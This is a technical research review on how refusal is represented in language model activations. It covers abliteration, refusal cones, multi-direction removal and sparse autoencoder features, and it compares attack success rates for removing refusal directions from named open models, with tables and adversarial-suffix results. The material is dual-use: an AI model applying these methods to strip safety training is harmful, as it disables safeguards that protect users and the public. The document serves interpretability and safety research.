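A cone can appear even when refusal depends on a single direction, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't show that a model has five refusal mechanisms or that an edit has to remove five directions.

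Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along s = (0.6, 0.8) is above 0.7. The activation is zero on harmless prompts and s on harmful ones, where the component is 1. Removing b₁ = (1, 0) from a harmful activation leaves (0, 0.8), whose component along s is 0.64, and removing b₂ = (0, 1) leaves (0.6, 0), whose component is 0.36, so the model complies in both cases. Removing any direction between b₁ and b₂ lowers the component at least as much as removing b₁ does. Adding 1.2 times any of these directions to a harmless activation gives a component of at least 0.72, which causes a refusal. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore passes both the removal test and the addition test, even though the model's decision depends only on the component along s.

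By the same arithmetic, higher-dimensional cones have weaker edges. If N perpendicular directions share the signal equally, removing one leaves 1 − 1/N of it, which is half for two directions and four-fifths for five. This fits the decline that Wollschläger and colleagues measured, though it doesn't show that real models work this way.

A cone shows that the refusal direction isn't unique, since removing any one of many quite different directions can be enough. This isn't a reason to remove several, because each direction in an ideal cone is sufficient on its own. Young makes the same point about multi-dimensional representations of refusal in general.

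The directions may still not be interchangeable. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept whichever worked best on each prompt. This beat removing one fixed direction and generating several randomly sampled replies, but the advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Different directions thus seem to work on somewhat different prompts, but an edit to the weights can't choose a new direction for each prompt.

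### Representational independence

A better test for separate mechanisms is whether removing one direction affects another. If the two are perpendicular, removing one doesn't change the component along the other within the same activation, but later layers can still connect them. For example, let v = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and the activation be (2, 3). Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 4). If v is removed first, the activation becomes (0, 3) and the layer adds nothing, so the component along r is 3 instead of 4.

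Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect by learning a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They removed one of the two directions and tracked the other's cosine similarity with the activations, layer by layer, on 128 harmful prompts. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions v and r are representationally independent if, at every layer l,

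cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l^(−v), r) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l^(−r), v)

where x_l is the normal activation and x_l^(−v) is the activation when v has been removed throughout the model. To find such directions, they added a penalty to the loss for the squared difference between the two sides of each equation. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it.

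The search found several directions. Removing any one of them worked better than removing a random vector, but each new direction tended to work less well than the last. When they were removed together from the smallest Gemma 2 model, attack success rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the success rate from removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means, taken from different layers, gave no such improvement.

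This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cone is. In the example with a single signal s, removing b₁ reduces the component along s, so b₁ would fail the independence test. But the penalty leaves out the last layers, where separate contributions could still combine into one decision. Also, only with four of the new directions did the edit beat a single difference-in-means direction, so most of what an edit needs may already lie along that one direction.

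The researchers also trained strings of text to suppress the first independent direction when appended to harmful requests. These strings got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. The training also rewarded agreeable replies, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of the effect.

### A dominant direction and its modifiers

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found directions that contributed less equally. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, and fitted a linear map Wx + b from its activations before training to those after it. They then used a singular value decomposition of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, to split the change into perpendicular directions ordered by size. One direction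 accounted for almost all of the change in the early layers, but it took more directions to account for the change in later layers.

Removing the largest direction from a late layer ended the fine-tuned model's refusals. Removing a much smaller direction from a middle layer affected only jailbreaks that set the request in an imaginary scenario and ask for a cheerful opening. The model still refused other jailbreaks.

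Some of the smaller directions work by changing the dominant one. One that responds to words like "fictional" and "hypothetical" weakens it. Another, which responds to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, strengthens it. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one alone, refusals still fell.

Wollschläger and colleagues cite this work as support for several independent refusal directions. It offers only partial support, because it found that one direction can influence another, which representational independence rules out. The method also detects only what the extra training changed. The model had already gone through safety training, and the new examples were full of jailbreaks, so it's not surprising that many of the small directions correspond to styles of jailbreak.

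*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes the dominance of a single refusal direction to the repetitive openings of refusals in training data. If almost every refusal begins with the same word, training pushes the activations for very different harmful prompts in the same direction. Labunets measures this with stable rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation in a set of vectors. For the first words of the training refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the frequency of the most common word. If 80% of refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1.25, while five equally common openings give 5. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings raised the stable rank of the activation changes and made removing a single direction less effective. One small model is limited evidence, but the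 result suggests that refusal geometry depends on the training data and could differ between model releases.

### Removing several directions together

Cone optimisation is slow because every step has to run the model forwards and backwards. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, estimates a refusal subspace in seconds on a laptop where the cone takes hours. The method records activations once and trains a classifier f to tell harmful from harmless prompts. It then averages the outer products of the classifier's gradients:

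M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The edit removes them together, each in proportion to its eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, the edit removes all of the first direction, half of the second and a tenth of the third.

Winninger compared attack success after removing one, three and five directions:

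| Model | Difference in means | Cone basis (1 / 3 / 5) | Fast estimate (1 / 3 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 67 / 72 / 72% | 77 / 75 / 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 76 / 78 / 79% | 73 / 72 / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52 / 56 / 56% | 52 / 83 / 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 23 / 28 / 34% | 20 / 62 / 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | not tested | 6 / 17 / 19% |

Adding directions from the cone helped only slightly, which makes sense if each was trained to be sufficient alone. The fast estimate gained much more from added directions, especially on Qwen3-8B. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, so general damage doesn't explain their results. It may explain part of the result for the smallest model, where removing random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%.

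Winninger concludes that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues reached 76.2% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by removing a single difference in means. Something else about Qwen3, such as its training or its use of reasoning before answering, may matter more. Winninger trained the cones with reasoning switched off, which could have put them at a disadvantage. Even with five directions, Qwen3-14B still refused most requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell for reasons Winninger could not explain.

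The later directions also behave unlike members of a refusal cone. On Qwen3-8B, adding the leading direction induced refusal. Adding the second did so for some prompts but soon produced nonsense, and adding the rest had little or no effect. Removing the later directions may be useful, but by definition, adding a refusal direction must also induce refusal.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that removing several directions works better than removing one. *WRDO* (2026) learns a single direction as a weighted mixture of directions from individual prompts. It scored 3.3 points below the refusal cone on one Qwen3 model, but 5.5 and 8.5 points above it on two OLMo models.

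### Other languages and other reasons to refuse

Most of these experiments used English prompts. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, fitted cones to activations from 18 languages in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each direction, they measured the margin between harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen 2.5, the leading direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in the other languages. The second direction averaged −0.9 outside English, so it ranked harmless prompts slightly above harmful ones. Once the cones had three dimensions, the smallest margin among sampled directions was close to zero in all three models. They conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages.

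They fitted their cones to stored activations and never removed or added the directions while a model ran, so these cones are a different kind of object from the original ones. If the margin is the difference between the two averages along a direction, geometry alone accounts for some of the decline. For example, if the difference in means is (3, 4), the margin is 5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0 along the perpendicular direction. The squared margins along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to a fixed total, so a large first margin leaves little for the rest. The result shows that the leading direction carries over to many languages, though not to the ones with the least training data, where even its margin was close to zero. It doesn't rule out that removing the other directions would have an effect.

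Wang, Miehling and colleagues (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026) tested more directly how many directions are needed. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the dimension of the smallest subspace that reliably controls it, such that adding further directions helps little. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Different estimation methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, as one would expect from a cone. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that eleven categories of refusal have distinct directions, and that steering with any of these directions has nearly the same effect.

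Refusals with other causes were harder to control. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even harmless questions, removing the direction estimated from harmful prompts had little effect. They then estimated new subspaces from refusals of harmless questions, but removing even five dimensions left the refusals in place on Llama and made the replies incoherent on Qwen. The exact number of dimensions is uncertain because the study used only two models and 50 test prompts per condition. Still, the contrast suggests that the direction removed by abliteration is tied to safety training and does not control every kind of refusal.

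## Clusters of refusal directions, and whether removing more of them helps

Each direction in a refusal cone is supposed to work alone. Other methods assume instead that refusal is spread over several closely related directions, which an edit should remove together. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues find these directions by clustering harmful prompts, and report much higher attack success than with a single direction. But their method also differs from the single-direction one in other ways, and later experiments suggest that one good direction is often enough.

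### Directions from a self-organising map

A self-organising map summarises a cloud of points with a small grid of units, each of which is a vector in the same space as the points. Piras and colleagues fit one to a model's activations on harmful prompts, taken just before the reply begins. At each training step, they pick a random activation x, find the unit closest to it and move that unit part of the way towards x. The unit's neighbours on the grid also move, but less:

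w_i ← w_i + α θ_i (x − w_i)

Here w_i is a unit, and α is a step size that shrinks during training. The factor θ_i is 1 for the closest unit and falls towards 0 for units further away on the grid. Suppose x is (4, 2), the closest unit is at (2, 2) and α is 0.5. That unit moves halfway, to (3, 2). A neighbour at (0, 2) with θ = 0.5 moves a quarter of the way, to (1, 2). After thousands of steps, the units cover the regions where harmful activations are dense, and neighbouring units represent similar activations.

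Each unit then replaces the harmful mean in the usual subtraction:

r_i = w_i − ν

The harmless prompts keep their single mean ν, because their activations varied less. A four-by-four grid therefore gives 16 candidate directions.

With only one unit, this becomes the difference in means. The single unit is always the closest, so it moves toward every activation. If the step size is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, the unit's position is the running average of the activations. For example, activations of 4, 8 and 6 move it to 4, 6 and 6, and the final 6 is their mean. Piras and colleagues also prove that a single unit with a fixed step size ends up near the mean, and that smaller steps bring it nearer.

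An automated search chooses which directions to remove. In each trial, it removes between two and seven of the 16 candidates, and an automatic judge scores the model's replies to a set of harmful validation prompts. The search uses that score to decide what to try next. There are 3,360 ordered selections of three directions and about 58 million of seven. The search tries at most 512 selections, so it can easily miss the best one.

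The order matters because the directions are not perpendicular and the method removes them one after another. Take an activation of (2, 1) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first direction gives (0, 1), and then removing the second gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first. In the opposite order, the result is (0, −0.6). Removing the whole refusal subspace at once would give (0, 0). The method repeats the removal after every layer, which shrinks these leftover components. It acts on activations while the model runs. Because one pass leaves something behind, it isn't exactly equivalent to a single edit of the weights, whereas removing just one direction is.

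### Results on eight models

Piras and colleagues tested eight chat models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. One of them, a Mistral model, had extra training to reroute its activations on harmful prompts as a defence. The table gives attack success in percent. The "gradient" column shows results for the best single direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

| Model | No removal | Difference in means | Gradient | Two map directions | Best of two to seven |
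|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B, defended | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 25.8 |

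The map directions did best on every model. They also beat two algorithms that tailor an adversarial prompt to each request, except on Llama 3, where one of the algorithms reached 91.2%. The last column slightly overstates performance because it uses the number of directions that scored highest on the test prompts, but the two-direction column does not have this problem.

Most of the improvement on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 came with the first two map directions, and five more added little. Refusal in these models may have two important dimensions, or the single direction may have been a poor one. Wollschläger and colleagues got nearly 80% on both models by removing a single difference-in-means direction. They used different tests, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points on Llama 3. Arditi and colleagues had compared directions from several token positions, whereas Piras and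 colleagues used only the last. Piras and colleagues also could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama 2.

The comparison also favors the map directions because of how they were chosen. The search selected them for attack success itself, while a simpler rule, based on the probability of words that begin refusals, selected the layer for the difference in means. Piras and colleagues don't report testing each of the 16 map directions alone, which would have taken only 16 trials and separated the benefit of searching from the benefit of removing more directions. They do report that removing four directions from a nine-unit grid reached 35.1% on Llama 2's validation prompts, while removing four from the 16-unit grid reached 54.7%, so the choice of directions clearly matters too.

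Llama 2 provides the strongest evidence for removing many directions. Its attack success rate rose steadily from 7.5% with two directions removed to 59.1% with seven, and a better-chosen pair would have to be far more effective to match that.

### What the extra directions remove

Many of the map directions are closely aligned with one another and with the difference in means, but they can still span several dimensions. For example, suppose the harmless mean is (0, 0) and two units sit at (4, 1) and (4, −1). The directions from the mean to the two units have a cosine similarity of 0.88, but removing the subspace they span deletes both the first coordinate, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the second, which separates one group of harmful prompts from another.

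The changes in Llama 2's activations are consistent with this. Removing seven directions reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.8 to 2.2, and the average distance of harmful activations from their own mean from 5.9 to 1.3. The edit therefore made the activations for harmful prompts more similar to one another and to those for harmless prompts. Across the eight models, attack success was higher when harmful activations were less spread out. This correlation is weak evidence that reducing the spread stops refusal, because removing more directions would tend to reduce the spread whether or not it affected refusal.

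Closing the gap between the means isn't always enough either. In Qwen 14B, removing two directions reduced the gap from 73.8 to 5.8, yet attack success was 75.5%, hardly more than with the difference in means. Removing more directions raised attack success to 91.8%, while the gap stayed about the same.

The clusters don't follow the usual categories of harm. Piras and colleagues compared a four-unit map with the four broad categories in their training prompts and found that the categories overlapped much more in the activations than the map's clusters did. A map assigns every activation to its nearest unit, so its clusters are bound to be fairly compact, but the overlap still shows that averaging each category separately would not give the same directions.

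They did not test how the edit affected knowledge, reasoning or other abilities. They measured side effects only as changes in the activations. In Llama 3, the spread of the harmless prompts also fell, from 1.32 to 1.04. This may not matter, or it could mean that the model distinguishes ordinary requests less well.

### Singular vectors

Gülmez (2025), in *Gabliteration*, takes a faster route to a refusal subspace. The method pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random and subtracts one activation from the other in each pair. It stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix D and takes the leading right singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the differences they account for. If R has the first k of these as its columns, the edit is

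P = R(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀ

W' = W − αPW

where α is the fraction to remove and λ is a ridge penalty. Gülmez introduces the penalty for numerical stability and estimates that it changes the projection by about 0.4% when λ is 0.1. But singular vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so RᵀR is the identity matrix and P is simply RRᵀ/(1 + λ). The penalty weakens the whole edit by about 9%, and α could do the same job.

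What the later singular vectors represent is a bigger problem. For a large number of random pairs, the average of the outer product ddᵀ, where d is one row of D, is

r rᵀ + Σ_h + Σ_n

The first term comes from the difference in means r. The other two are the covariances of the harmful and harmless activations, which describe how prompts vary within each group. Suppose r = (3, 0) and the two covariances add up to variances of 1 and 4 along the two axes. The total is then 9 + 1 = 10 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The first singular vector is (1, 0), the refusal direction, and the second is (0, 1), along which harmful and harmless prompts have the same average. The second direction ranks as high as it does only because prompts vary a lot along it, perhaps by topic or length.

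Gülmez warns that removing more directions may remove some that the model needs for other tasks, and recommends removing only a few. Young gives a reason to remove more than one: if refusal is spread over correlated directions, the parts that remain after a single-direction edit can trigger it again.

Gülmez's own comparison doesn't show that several directions are necessary. On five models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, singular vectors lowered the refusal rate by 87 percentage points. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that produces only one direction when there are two groups, lowered it by 89 points. The difference was not statistically significant. Gülmez preferred singular vectors because they took 40% less computing time.

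### Counting the dimensions

If an edit fully removes k perpendicular directions from a residual stream with d coordinates, the edited matrices can write to only d − k dimensions. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so removing one direction leaves 4,095 dimensions and removing seven leaves 4,089, a loss of 0.17%.

Activations vary more along some directions than others, and clustering and singular vectors both tend to select directions along which prompts differ a lot. Seven directions make up only 0.17% of a 4,096-dimensional space, but if they held 30% of the variation among ordinary prompts, removing them would erase that 30%. The number of directions removed is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Removing random directions is also a poor guide, because they usually carry very little of the variation.

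Winninger and Gülmez both try to limit the damage by removing only part of some directions. Removing fractions of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 of three directions amounts, by a rough count, to removing 1.6 dimensions. But a half-removed direction still carries information, and later layers could amplify what remains.

### Models that needed only one direction

In their work on steering dimensionality, Wang and colleagues found that one direction was sufficient for refusals of harmful requests. They counted adding directions as successful only if it induced refusal, and removing them only if it suppressed refusal. In both cases, the reply also had to remain coherent.

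They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in three ways, all from the differences between harmful and harmless activations. One way used singular vectors. Another used the centres found by k-means, a clustering method similar to a self-organising map but without the grid. With one cluster, k-means also gives the difference in means. One direction from either method was enough on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. That kind of instruction had restored many refusals in Llama 2.

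The third method was principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference before looking for directions. That average is the difference in means, which is the usual refusal direction, so the analysis discards it. Agnihotri and colleagues did much the same by centring their two groups separately. The method predictably failed to give effective control on Llama, but it still worked on Qwen, which is consistent with a refusal cone.

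On Qwen, removing three or five dimensions started to make replies incoherent and lowered the success score. This makes the result harder to interpret, because removing the extra directions might have suppressed a few more refusals if it had not damaged the replies.

The Qwen result agrees with Piras and colleagues, who reached 88.1% on the same model with one direction and only 93.7% with several. Their 15.1% for Llama 3 with one direction is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' success on Llama 3.1. The models are not identical, but the discrepancy is another reason to suspect that Piras and colleagues used a poor direction for Llama 3. The best evidence for removing several directions comes from Qwen3-8B, where Winninger got much better results by doing so, but Wang and colleagues did not test that model.

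### Deleting a signal and reversing it

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared the difference in means with iterative null-space projection on five open chat models. The second method trains a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. This produces a list of directions that each carry some information about whether a prompt is harmful.

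Deleting the whole list of directions was consistently weaker than removing one difference in means, which suggests that the number of directions removed is not what matters most. Moving activations to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary, instead of deleting their components, worked about as well as removing the difference in means.

The two interventions move activations to different places. If harmful prompts sit at 2 along some direction and harmless ones at −2, deleting the component moves a harmful prompt to 0, halfway between the groups, while reversing it moves the prompt to −2, among the harmless ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara saw this pattern in the activations and suggest that models represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. Marshall and colleagues' objection to plain ablation offers a simpler explanation, that zero is an arbitrary value and harmless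 prompts may not lie there.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that removing only the leading directions kept most of the effect, with perplexity close to that of the unedited model. The later directions carried information about harm, but removing them did little to stop refusal.

### Representing refusal and stopping it

These results are easier to reconcile because the number of dimensions that represent refusal can differ from the number that an edit has to remove. Suppose some harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0) and others (0, 1), while harmless prompts are at (0, 0), so that harmful prompts occupy two dimensions. If a model refuses whenever the sum of the coordinates is above 0.8, removing the single direction (0.71, 0.71) stops every refusal, because it brings the sum to zero for both kinds of harmful prompt. If another model has the same activations but refuses whenever either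 coordinate is above 0.4, no single direction works and an edit has to remove both dimensions. The number an edit has to remove therefore depends on how later layers use the activations.

Clustering, singular vectors and classifiers describe only the activations, so they cannot distinguish these two models. Stable rank, which Labunets uses to describe refusal training, cannot distinguish them either. Labunets lists the gap between stable rank and causal control of refusal as a limitation.

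*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares how training changed activations on harmful prompts with how it changed them on harmless ones, and finds the largest direction in the difference between the two changes. This direction had an average cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Despite the higher similarity in Gemma, removing a single direction worked half as well there as on Qwen in the experiments of Piras and colleagues. Using the higher Gemma figure from Wollschläger and colleagues, the two models come out about equal.

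A more direct approach is to count how many directions must be removed before refusal stops, though this can still overestimate the number needed. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found 22 directions for refusal, suppressed them cumulatively on 350 harmful requests, and recorded when each refusal first disappeared. Requests involving physical harm or harassment tended to need more directions. But if a refusal stops when the tenth direction is removed, removing the tenth alone might have been enough. Showing that all ten were necessary would require restoring the others.

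### Directions from topic-matched prompts

Removing several directions also doesn't help if they are badly estimated. A harmful prompt about hacking and a harmless one about cooking differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses, so the difference between their activations mixes the two. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) tried to remove the effect of topic by using harmful and harmless prompts on the same subjects. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories, wrote matching harmless prompts, such as ones about defensive security for hacking, and used a self-organising map to extract a direction for each category.

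Qwen 3.5 2B originally refused all ten test prompts. Directions from unmatched prompts ended every refusal when Petrov edited any one of six layers. The nine matched directions never removed more than one refusal at any layer or strength Petrov tried.

Petrov argues that the topic difference makes the direction long enough to have an effect. Without it, the difference between activations was about a tenth as long, which would make the edit too weak to matter. This can't be true of the standard edit, which first scales the direction to length one. It could be true if the software skipped that step. The edit's strength would then be proportional to the square of the length, so a direction a tenth as long would have a hundredth of the effect.

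Petrov's measurements support this reading. Petrov compared the directions with the activation differences between 18 pairs of refused and answered prompts on the same topics. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the unmatched directions and 0.60 for the matched ones, which an extra step had made perpendicular to each other. A gap this small is unlikely to explain the difference between complete success and complete failure. Petrov also argues that the extra step diluted the refusal signal by spreading the edit over nine directions, but fully removing eight more perpendicular directions doesn't weaken the removal of the first.

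The experiment therefore doesn't establish that topic-matched prompts are useless. Repeating it with directions of equal length would show whether the topic component contributes anything besides length. It would also help to use more test prompts and a more conventional model, since most layers in the model tested don't use standard transformer attention.

### Refusal in the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and this text can sustain a refusal even after an intervention on the model's activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They subtracted a multiple of one difference-in-means direction from the model's activations and measured how often it complied with 100 harmful requests that it had originally refused.

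| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Steering was much less effective when it kept the original reasoning, which the model had written before refusing. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, compliance reached 94%. Pasting that new reasoning into the model without steering produced compliance in about half the cases.

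Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the written reasoning encode refusal jointly, so a single direction doesn't fully capture it. But the same direction produced success rates of both 39% and 94%, so a low rate in a reasoning model doesn't show that an edit needs more directions, because the written reasoning may be restoring the refusal. Abliteration changes the weights permanently, so an abliterated model also writes its reasoning under the influence of the edit. This most resembles the 94% condition, although removing a direction is a different operation from subtracting a multiple of it, and the experiment covers only one model.

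The model's unsteered reasoning often included ethical grounds for refusing, which the steered reasoning left out. Yang and colleagues did not test whether deleting those passages alone would change the answer.

They also checked two ways of counting this model's refusals against 50 responses they had labelled by hand. A search for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%. Gülmez's method counts refusals by matching phrases, so it could appear to succeed on a reasoning model when many refusals remain.

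## Refusal categories and sparse autoencoder features as finer targets

Most abliteration methods treat refusal as a single behaviour, but models decline requests for many reasons. They may refuse to help with crimes, explain that they cannot watch a video, or ask what an incomplete question means. The usual refusal direction also captures many other differences between harmful and harmless prompts. If researchers could separate the direction's components, an edit might remove only the part that causes refusal.

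### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), a study of refusal features, describes its two parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a strength z_j for each entry on the list, and a decoder adds the entries back up:

z = f(W_enc h) and ĥ = Σ z_j d_j + b

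Here d_j is the direction of the j-th feature, b is a constant, and f sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping few features active. Some versions enforce this sparsity by keeping only the k largest strengths. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

The training data are activations from a large body of general text, with no labels for harm or refusal. A difference in means, by contrast, depends entirely on the two sets of prompts. Averaging the decoder's formula over each set and subtracting shows what goes into it:

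r = Σ (mean z_j on harmful − mean z_j on harmless) d_j + e

The constant b cancels, and e is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Every feature whose average activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts contributes to r, whether or not it affects refusal. Suppose harmful prompts raise a refusal feature d₁ by 4 and a danger feature d₂ by 3, and the two are perpendicular. Then r̂ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂. A harmless prompt about road accidents might have the activation 5d₂. Removing r̂ changes this to −2.4d₁ + 3.2d₂, while removing only d₁ would leave it unchanged.

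*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 active at a time, and found that the refusal direction mixes features for hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, apology and similar matters of tone. Only one of these features produced the opening word that carried the causal effect. In small models, much of the refusal direction may therefore concern how a refusal sounds.

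However, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations of single layers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with their reconstructions. This worsened the model's average loss on ordinary text from 2.86 to between 2.99 and 3.17. An intervention can avoid this by adding back what the reconstruction leaves out. The autoencoders were also trained on the base model, before chat training. Their reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after the autoencoders were trained further on chats. Features learned from general text can therefore miss part of what safety training added.

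### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues first divided refusal by its cause. They assembled eleven sets of prompts that a model should decline or question. Most concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two covered requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two covered incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last came from XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a difference in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones.

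On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and the XSTest set were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for inability and unclear requests. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

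The subject matter of the prompts doesn't fully explain them either. Every category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the safety prompts as requests on the same topics that were beyond the model's abilities, then recomputed the direction. Steering Gemma with the new direction made it cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 refusals, up from 6. But rewriting the safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect, so the method only partly controlled refusal style.

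Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and wrongly refusing harmless ones. At the highest strength, Gemma refused about 90% or more of both, but this is a weak test of whether the directions are equivalent, since any strong enough push towards refusal would have the same result. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99% of harmful prompts with every direction, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 38 to 82%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off curves differ at moderate strengths. Even so, the effects were surprisingly similar for directions this far apart.

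The wording of the refusals varied more. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its inability to act, even when the request was for help with a theft. With the direction from incomplete questions, 76% cited an unclear request. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, where safety was still the most common reason given with the first direction, at 48%.

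### Why adding and removing give different results

Removing a direction derived from safety prompts had a less uniform effect. It cut Gemma's refusals to 0 to 15% in the safety categories, but the model still declined 34 to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. On Llama 3 and Qwen, the corresponding figures were 11 to 49%. These are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the test prompts from those Gemma refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before the direction was removed.

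These remaining refusals do not necessarily mean the edit failed. A text-only model asked to transcribe a recording should say that it cannot, because otherwise it would probably invent a transcript.

Directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed, as a three-coordinate example shows. Let one category have the activation (1, 1, 0) and another (1, 0, 1), with harmless prompts at zero. The cosine similarity between their directions is 0.5, within the typical range. If the model refuses based on the first coordinate, adding either direction raises that coordinate equally. Removing the first category's direction reduces (1, 1, 0) to zero but changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which leaves half the refusal signal. Removing their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5) before scaling, takes the first coordinate to zero in both.

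Joad and colleagues report that removing the direction computed from a single refusal category stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one computed from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 81.1%. They conclude that the categories share a substantial common component.

Their detailed results support this less well than the headline figure does. Evenly mixed prompts stopped only 45.8% of Gemma's refusals on average. The 81.1% came from the best of five sets that the researchers had also filtered for short questions and curt refusals. A curated set from just one of the source datasets, WildGuardMix, stopped 75.8%, while another from the same dataset stopped 1.8%. Mixing categories therefore isn't necessary, and the choice of prompts within a category can matter far more than the category. The weak single-category directions may have been poor estimates, since the researchers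 took all of Gemma's directions from the same layer and token position, which may not suit every category.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the common component. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered ones scores 0.85. Adding the average direction of the ten highest-scoring features increased refusal in much the same way as adding the difference in means, whereas random features had much weaker effects. Directions rebuilt from each category's top features had cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

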